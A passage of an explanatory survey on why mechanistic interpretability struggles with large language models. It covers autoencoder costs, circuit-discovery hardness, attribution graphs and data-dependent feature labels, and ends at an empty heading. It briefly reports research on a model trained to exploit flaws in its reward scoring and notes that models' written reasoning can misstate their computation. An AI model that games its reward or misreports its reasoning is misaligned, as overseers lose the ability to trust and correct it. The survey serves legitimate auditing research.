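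Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training the autoencoders took roughly a fifth of that, or 6.3 × 10²². A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 175,000 hours, which would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 at a rental price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. This estimate leaves out storage and the cost of running the Gemma models to collect their activations. A large AI company can easily afford this, but most university groups cannot. Mistakes are also expensive, because if a concept is missing from the autoencoder's list, researchers have to change the settings and train again to find out whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it.

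A feature list is also specific to one model, so Google DeepMind had to start again for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of every model in that family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained more than 1 trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

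Part of the growth comes from describing how layers work together. The new release includes cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A feature that a cross-layer transcoder finds at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A network with 10 layers has 55 such links, and one with 60 layers has 1,830. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google needed specialised software for sparse data to keep the complexity growing only linearly. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

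### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A computer can search for circuits automatically, but it cannot try every candidate. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) investigated whether a cleverer search could find the right circuit without trying them all. They considered simple networks made only of layers of neurons, without attention, and defined the task as finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network. The circuit has to match the network on a single input in one version of the task and on every possible input in the other.

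They proved that both versions are NP-hard. A fast method for either would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A method counts as fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

One of their proofs turns a well-known hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide, from a list of people and which pairs are friends, whether some group of k people are all friends with one another. The network has a neuron for each person and each friendship, plus an input and an output. A friendship neuron activates only when the neurons for both people are active, and the output activates only when there are at least as many active friendship neurons as there are pairs in a group of k people.

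For k = 3, the output needs three friendships, which involve at least three people. They involve exactly three only if those people are all friends with one another. So a circuit of eight neurons (three people, three friendships, the input and the output) can produce the network's output only if such a group exists. Anyone with a fast way to find the smallest circuit could use it to solve the puzzle.

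Finding circuits is still hard when we look only for small ones. GPT-2 XL has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible groups of just five neurons. Small circuits in large networks would be easy to find if the work grew explosively only with the size of the circuit, and not with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this if a second widely held conjecture is true. They also found that approximate versions of the problem remain infeasible.

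The same researchers analysed many more tasks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). For example, finding the smallest set of neurons that would change the output when patched or ablated is also intractable. Some less ambitious tasks are tractable, such as finding neurons that are active on one given set of inputs and inactive on another. This only requires running the network on each input and reading the activations.

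Another tractable task is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. One way is to put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the behaviour survives, more are switched off, and if it fails, some are switched back on. Halving the gap each time leads to a point where the behaviour survives but switching off the next neuron breaks it. With 307,200 neurons, this takes about 19 tests. The remaining circuit might still contain 200,000 neurons, though, and the search guarantees only that at least one of them is necessary.

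These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the networks in the proofs have connections chosen to encode a puzzle, and training might never produce networks like that. Many practical scheduling problems also belong to an NP-hard class, yet companies solve them every day. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this possibility for neural networks, but their proofs do not resolve the question because they do not show what training typically produces. Researchers rely on search methods that often find small circuits but cannot guarantee that no smaller one exists.

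### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Size also makes an explanation hard to check. The most thorough check is to run the network on every possible input, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened the check by turning each explanation into a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. An explanation scores well if its proof is short and the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one.

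They tried this on 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no layers of neurons. The task was to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and four numbers was the longest sequence for which the researchers could check every input. They found that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, so 50 receives almost 500 times as much as 45.

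This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Because the head averages the numbers it copies, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. A proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model fails one of these checks, the proof has to count every input that depends on that check as a mistake, even if the model would have answered some of them correctly. An even shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst about them.

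| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the model | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention depends on the size of a number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation again but loses 25 points. Part of the loss is because the explanation is only approximately true. For models whose attention was closer to the simplified description, Gross and colleagues obtained a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

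This scoring is stricter than ordinary ablation because a proof must assume that the unexplained parts behave as harmfully as they could, and the result holds for all inputs in the range. But the score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one mathematical trick, the guarantee from the sub-cubic proof dropped from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the model and the explanation of it had not changed.

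Assuming the worst about every error becomes a serious problem as networks get deeper. Suppose a calculation has ten stages and each could throw the result off by up to 10%. If every error inflates the result, the total error can reach 159%, whereas random errors would usually partly cancel and leave about 32%. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention head. When they simplified each of its parameter grids separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could follow for why the errors cancel. They suggest that settling for estimates that hold in typical cases might avoid the problem.

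*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The results from Gross and colleagues are for a toy task, and errors can build up in far more places in a model with dozens of layers.

### Whether larger networks have clearer parts

Larger networks would be less of a problem if their parts were easier to understand. They might be, because a network with more neurons has less need to store several features in each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image-recognition networks. They ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million, and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images.

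Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of a network and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images would activate the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, covering 767 units. With natural photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, where guessing would give 50%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The 80% figure overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the new images were extreme cases. Performance fell sharply on images with less extreme activations.

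Cammarata's 2026 essay gives evidence for the opposite. Neurons became narrower in his larger versions of InceptionV1, and his percentages for GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B suggest a similar trend in language models. But those percentages are weak evidence about size, because he counted different things in the two models, which also differ in design and training.

The two sets of results on vision networks could both be right. Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks that differed in design as well as size, while Cammarata trained versions of one design. A neuron that responds to a narrower category is also not always easier for a person to recognise. A neuron for one make of car may be harder to identify from nine photographs than a neuron for cars in general. Even if each neuron in Qwen3-32B took half as long to understand as one in GPT-2 XL, going through all of them would take 2.7 times as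 long.

### Networks trained to be readable

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants interpretable networks will have to train for interpretability directly. OpenAI researchers tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest values in each grid of parameters and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

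To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they ablated as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a set standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models equally good at predicting code. The small circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing them from an otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance.

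One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's value to the end, where it determines which closing mark the network produces. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could inspect them all.

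Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. The researchers predicted that the model could mistake a long nested list for an ordinary one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even so, predicting a new mistake is a harder test than describing behaviour people have already seen.

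*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single parameters in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matching sparse and ordinary pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Parameters that are zero need no explanation, and in the sparse models a substantial fraction of the rest had an explanation of their own, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models.

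Gao and colleagues made their models easier to read, but describe them as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Most parameters end up as zero, but training still has to calculate an adjustment for every one, because any of them might become important later. If 1 in 1,000 parameters is nonzero, training a model with 10 million nonzero parameters means keeping track of 10 billion.

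Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Adding positions while keeping the number of working parameters fixed improved both performance and readability. However, the researchers have not yet managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of working parameters, while GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion.

Researchers have also begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. The training rewards output that nearly matches the original model's when part of the calculation runs in each model. If this works well enough, people could study the more readable sparse model in place of the original. The results are preliminary, and researchers must train a new sparse model for each model they want to explain.

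## How long an explanation takes and how fast models change

A sparse model trained to explain another model is useful only while people still care about that other model. The same is true of a circuit that researchers trace by hand. Tracing a circuit can take months, and by the time researchers finish, newer models may have replaced the one they studied.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 Small is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could get it with a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and give the one that is left.

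Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A language model scores every possible next token, and a gap of d between two scores makes the higher-scoring token eᵈ times as likely as the other. The average gap here was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. In ordinary activation patching, such a change spreads through the whole network, so it is unclear whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues let the change reach the output only by a direct route. Once they had found the heads that directly affect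 the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on.

The circuit's main steps resemble the simple rule. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this record to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

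The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank to 3.10, which is 87% of its original size. The loss is larger when measured in odds, as the right name went from being 35 times as likely as the wrong one to 22 times as likely.

The circuit also includes eight "backup" heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, these took over the copying, so the gap fell by only 5%. To look for anything else they had missed, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did when they chose the heads at random. But a search designed to find failures identified sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, so parts outside the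 circuit must matter too.

Wang and colleagues also could not explain how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend, and did not study the layers of neurons. Ablating any one of those layers after the first had little effect on performance, but ablating all of them left the model unable to do the task. The researchers also skipped some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

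Researchers still use the example. Seven years after GPT-2's release, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the same task in the same model, partly because new findings can be compared with the earlier circuit studies.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 Small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether circuit methods work on a large model. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but only how it gets from the correct answer to the letter A, B, C or D, not how it determines which answer is correct.

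This step is hard for language models. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored 32% when the researchers judged it on the text of the answers, but 26% when they judged it on the letters, where guessing would give 25%. The full model scored 68% on the letters. Researchers could not have found this circuit by studying the smaller version, because it lacks the skill.

The standard methods worked. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons) that accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Patching all 45 at once recovered most of the model's performance on six topics it handles well. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the right answer and copy it.

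Lieberum and colleagues studied how these heads pick the right letter. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another called a key at each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers found that three dimensions were enough to describe this matching. The keys for the four letters sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer.

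The researchers guessed that the corners stood for positions in the list, such as "first item" and "second item". If the corners represented only position, the heads should work equally well with other labels. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all, and Chinchilla itself did badly. The heads apparently track both an item's place in the list and the particular letter next to it.

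Much of the rest remained unknown. The two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller effect once the researchers counted indirect routes, which they could not satisfactorily explain. They had only preliminary evidence about the parts that feed the correct letter heads. They called the work "very labor intensive", and Nanda, a co-author, called it a "many month manual slog". Finding the important components scaled fairly well to a large model, but working out what they compute was slow and gave mixed results.

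### How an attribution graph is made

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic had automated much of the search. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which take five steps to produce. The sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas can illustrate these steps.

1. **Build a readable replacement.** A cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features stands in for the model's layers of neurons. It is imperfect, so the researchers add error terms that make up the difference on this prompt. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on this prompt.

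2. **Trace which features feed which.** A program calculates the direct contribution of every active feature to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, the contributions add up. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1 to the later feature's input.

3. **Prune.** The program discards features and connections that contribute little to the answer.

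4. **Label and group by hand.** A person reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, gives it a label, and groups features that have related meanings and play similar roles. In the example, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", while "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". There is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

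5. **Test on the original model.** The researchers settle their labels and groups first, then suppress each group. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it continue with something other than a capital.

The method still takes so much human time because of the fourth step. If each attempt takes three hours, in line with Anthropic's estimate, and a quarter of attempts give satisfying insight, each success takes about 12 hours. Lindsey and colleagues say that even the findings from successful attempts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

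Later tools made the first three steps easier for other people. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable parameters. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, the library can also display the graphs and change features to test them. It needs a transcoder already trained for the model. The 2026 method from Arora and colleagues doesn't need one because it traces circuits through the model's own neurons.

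The original graphs did not explain attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends them to show how these patterns arise from interactions between features at different positions. This fills an important gap but gives people more to read. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, 10,000 pairs might help to explain why a head attends from one position to the other.

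Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published joint replications and extensions of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. One of the five, Goodfire, tried the method on a behaviour that Michael Hanna and colleagues had already explained. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looks at how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Hanna's team had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is.

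Goodfire's graph also contained readable features related to large numbers, but some behaved differently from Hanna's neurons. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire had chosen its features from a single prompt, which may account for some of the difference. The replication supports the claim that the method finds interpretable parts, but two careful studies of one small model produced different accounts of the same behaviour.

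### From one word to a long run

An attribution graph explains a model's choice of one token, but it can sometimes reveal a plan that covers several more. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

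AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and code editors to carry out tasks, can work for hours. If one run produces 50,000 tokens, explaining all of them at three hours per token would take one person 150,000 hours, or 75 working years. Many tokens are routine and need no explanation, but someone still has to find the ones that matter.

Even 50,000 graphs would not explain the run, because each graph takes all the earlier text as given. If an agent deletes a file at token 40,000, the graph might show that the decision depended on a note it wrote at token 2,000. Explaining why the agent wrote that note requires another graph, which may point to something earlier still. Some of the text also comes from outside the model, such as a web page the agent opened. To explain the run, a person has to connect a few decisions across the graphs and the outside text.

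Reading the model's own written reasoning would be much faster, but that reasoning may not match the model's computation. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told O'Reilly in an interview that models sometimes claim to be doing a calculation when they are guessing. He also said his team had not studied in depth how models that reason in writing differ from those that answer immediately. Anthropic says that analysing the thousands of words in modern chains of reasoning will require better methods, and perhaps help from AI in understanding the results.

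### What carries over to the next model

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. It counts 17 changes of the lead on this index from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would have changed about three times in the five months between the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the publication of its attribution graphs.

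A model can remain in use after better ones appear, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was still in commercial use when the study came out. The delay between a model's release and a study explaining it has also become shorter. The study of the indirect-object circuit came out three years after GPT-2, and the Chinchilla study came out about one year after Chinchilla. Still, an explanation is much more useful if it also applies to the next model.

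The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue that if the hypothesis is false, the effort to understand language models would almost certainly fail, because each network might have its own procedure for every task.

The evidence suggests that types of parts carry over between models more reliably than whole circuits. One example is the induction head. When a token appears a second time, this head attends to whatever followed it the first time, so after "Aunt Sally … Aunt" it helps to predict "Sally". Researchers first described induction heads in tiny models, and Wang and colleagues found them again in GPT-2 Small. There, however, they helped to signal that a name such as "John" had been repeated, and where it had first appeared, so someone who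 assumed they did their usual job would have misunderstood the circuit.

Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the probability of the correct name, which they thought might keep the model from being too confident. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lower the probability of "Austin" just when it is the likely answer, and they suggest a similar purpose. The two models are very different, so this may be a common pattern, though neither group is sure what these heads and features are for.

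Whole circuits can differ even between closely related models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either of the two names. Wang and colleagues concluded that the larger model may do something more complicated.

Further training can also change a model's features. Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned features for particular kinds of harmful content, then combined them into general features for harmful requests when it was trained to be an assistant. If so, a list of the model's features compiled before assistant training could remain accurate and still omit the ones that matter most for how the assistant refuses requests.

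None of these comparisons measures how much carries over. Doing so would be hard because two explanations can differ due to the methods as well as the models, as Goodfire's replication suggests. Researchers can still save time by using an old explanation to decide what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with a hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it. Nanda found the Chinchilla study encouraging for the same reason. He guessed that circuits are messy at every scale, so researchers can learn about the mess in small models, where experiments are much faster. This approach is limited to skills that small models have.

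### Handing the work to AI agents

If human labour is the bottleneck, AI could do more of the work. Lieberum and colleagues called for automation in 2023, and Barez and colleagues now treat automated interpretability as one of six main approaches in the field. An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on another model. It might ablate an attention head, read the result, propose an explanation and choose the next experiment. Many copies can work at once, which is useful when there are thousands of heads to search.

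So far, tools for reading a model's activations have not clearly helped such agents (Karvonen et al., 2026). The tools may reveal little that an agent could not learn from the model's behaviour, or the agents may not yet use them well. Better agents would help only in the second case.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent has discovered anything. If the test is to find a circuit that has already been published, the agent may have read about it in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the indirect-object circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The description names the main types of heads and refers to published replications and tutorials, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research. It also says that the S-inhibition heads suppress the score for "John",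 without mentioning that they do this by changing where the name mover heads attend. An examiner who only checked for the right types of heads might give this answer a high mark, though it required no experiment.

When a circuit is new, an agent can't rely on remembering a published explanation, but there is also no published answer to compare its work with, so people have to check it. This limits the time saved. Suppose that explaining a prompt takes two hours of tracing and labelling and one hour of checking. Even if an agent did the tracing and labelling instantly, a person could explain only three times as many prompts as before. Going faster would mean automating the checking too, and trusting one AI system to judge explanations of another.

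Optimists reply that the progress making models harder to explain will also make AI better at explaining them, perhaps in time to be useful. This is plausible, since much of the work is writing code and running routine experiments. But if better agents halve the time needed to explain each token while the typical run doubles in length, explaining a whole run takes as long as before. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if AI progress helps interpretability more than it increases the models' own abilities, and there is no sign of that yet in Karvonen's result.

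### Amodei's race

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability research and AI progress. In a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, he wrote that people's lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He would bet on a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought that AI systems with the combined abilities of "a country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted to speed up interpretability so that it would be ready before the most powerful systems were.

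Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That year has not arrived, but the field was far from the goal when he set it. A month earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had warned that their method was very likely to miss important safety-relevant computations. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems.

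The goal is easier than explaining everything a model does, because an inspector can detect a problem without understanding the whole network. But it is hard to know whether a method has found most of a model's problems when nobody has a full list of them. One solution is to plant a problem. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring used during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers found features representing such flaws that were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were unrelated to the topic.

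When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for the flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", so those features played a part. But the graph showed that ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more to the chocolate answer, and an inspector would have had little reason to suspect them. The researchers also knew which flaws the developers had trained the model to exploit, an advantage that someone inspecting an ordinary model would not have.

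## How the data examined limits the explanation

To inspect an ordinary model, researchers have to choose a collection of text or images, run the network on it, and infer what each part does from the inputs that activate it. Their description may be accurate for that collection but miss what a part does on other inputs. For example, a feature used for addition also helps to work out the dates of journal articles.

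### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested how much descriptions of neurons depend on the collection of sentences examined. BERT is a Google language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron. The researchers took one neuron at a time and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

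Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported a historical event. In a sample from online novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear description of the neuron that failed on the other two.

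Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and 33 random directions in activation space to find out how common this was. They mixed in 29 random sets of ten sentences, and the judges did not know which sets were random. Two judges agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

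People found meaning in randomly chosen directions as often as in neurons, although there is no reason to think that BERT uses those directions. Much of the pattern must therefore come from the sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the neighbours differ between collections. Some patterns came from the judges themselves. The most generous judge found 1.6 patterns per set, and the strictest found 0.56.

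Some meanings held across collections. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend in any single collection, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. Chance would produce trends in all four collections for about one pair in 13 million, so the 1.9% is good evidence of consistent meanings. Still, more than nine in ten of the trends in any one collection were missing from at least one of the others.

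### Beyond the strongest activations

The ten strongest sentences in a collection of 200,000 are only one in every 20,000, and they may be unusual in other ways. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences that differed most from the rest took up 48% of all the top-ten places, but removing these sentences did not make the illusion go away.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also looked at weaker activations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The strongest activations of one feature were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker ones also occurred for similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. The researchers argue that the strongest activations affect the model most and that very weak ones mean little.

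It makes sense to start with a feature's strongest activations, but weaker ones can also matter because there can be many more of them. If a feature has strength 10 on one token in a million and strength 1 on one token in 10,000, the weak cases outnumber the strong ones by 100 to 1. Together they add ten times as much to the model's activations.

Calling something a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" implies that the text concerns the bridge whenever the feature is active, and that the feature is active whenever the text concerns the bridge. Reading the text that activates a feature tests only the first claim. To test it, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. They found the second claim much harder to test because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence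 of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and in each one the feature had the highest average activation.

Researchers can also test a description on inputs chosen to challenge it. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, so it looked like a typo detector. It did not respond to typos in English prose, but it responded to similar bugs in two other programming languages and to division by zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, and they suspect that other features represent other kinds of code errors.

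Later studies adopted some of these precautions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur and leaves weaker activations to future work. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes labelling features from examples across the whole range of activation strengths.

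### What silence proves

If a feature is never active in the sample, there is nothing from which to describe it. How much this silence proves depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the feature is active on a share p of all tokens, and the sample consists of n independent tokens. The chance of never seeing it active is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a feature activates at rate p per token, the chance that it stays silent for n independently sampled tokens drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So if we see no activations in n tokens, we can say with 95% confidence that the feature's rate is at most 3/n. After a million silent tokens, the rate could still be as high as three per million, which would mean three million activations in a trillion tokens of use. Lowering the limit to one activation per billion tokens takes three billion silent tokens.

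Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in their largest list were dead. Under the 3/n rule, any one of them could still be active on up to 300,000 tokens in a trillion. The rule's 95% confidence also applies to each feature separately. If a million features were each active on an average of 3 tokens in 10 million, about 50,000 of them would never be active in the sample.

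The limit is weaker for real text because tokens from the same document are not independent. A million tokens might come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. For a feature that responds to the topic of a document, the sample size is then closer to 1,000, and the topic could appear in up to 3 documents in 1,000. The rule also holds only if the sample resembles the text the model will process in use. A feature that is inactive on every novel in a sample could still be active often on computer code, however many novels the sample contains.

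### How common a concept must be

An autoencoder can also miss concepts that do appear in its data. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even Templeton and colleagues' largest list of features covered only about 60% of them. They also compared their lists with how often concepts occur in text, using 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

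A list had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features in the list. The largest list had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were live, so it had an even chance of containing a concept mentioned slightly less than once in every 12 million tokens.

By the same rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, or 83 times as many. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, it would also need 83 times as much data. The compute needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

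A concept without its own feature may still be present in the activations. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They also could not tell whether it was a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in Claude's that mattered, because the two were very similar.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) identifies one reason why rare features are hard to learn. Training averages its adjustments over many inputs, so the average adjustment to a feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. All else being equal, a feature active on one input in a million learns 1,000 times more slowly than one active on one input in 1,000. The paper proposes a training rule that cancels this effect, although no such rule can help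 with a concept that is absent from the data. It reports better learning of rare features in tests that include artificial data with 16,384 known features.

When Goodfire added web text and other sources to a collection of chat conversations, its autoencoder learned a wider range of features but also had far more dead and very rare ones. Goodfire suggests that examples of any given feature may have been spaced too far apart during training.

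### When the inputs change

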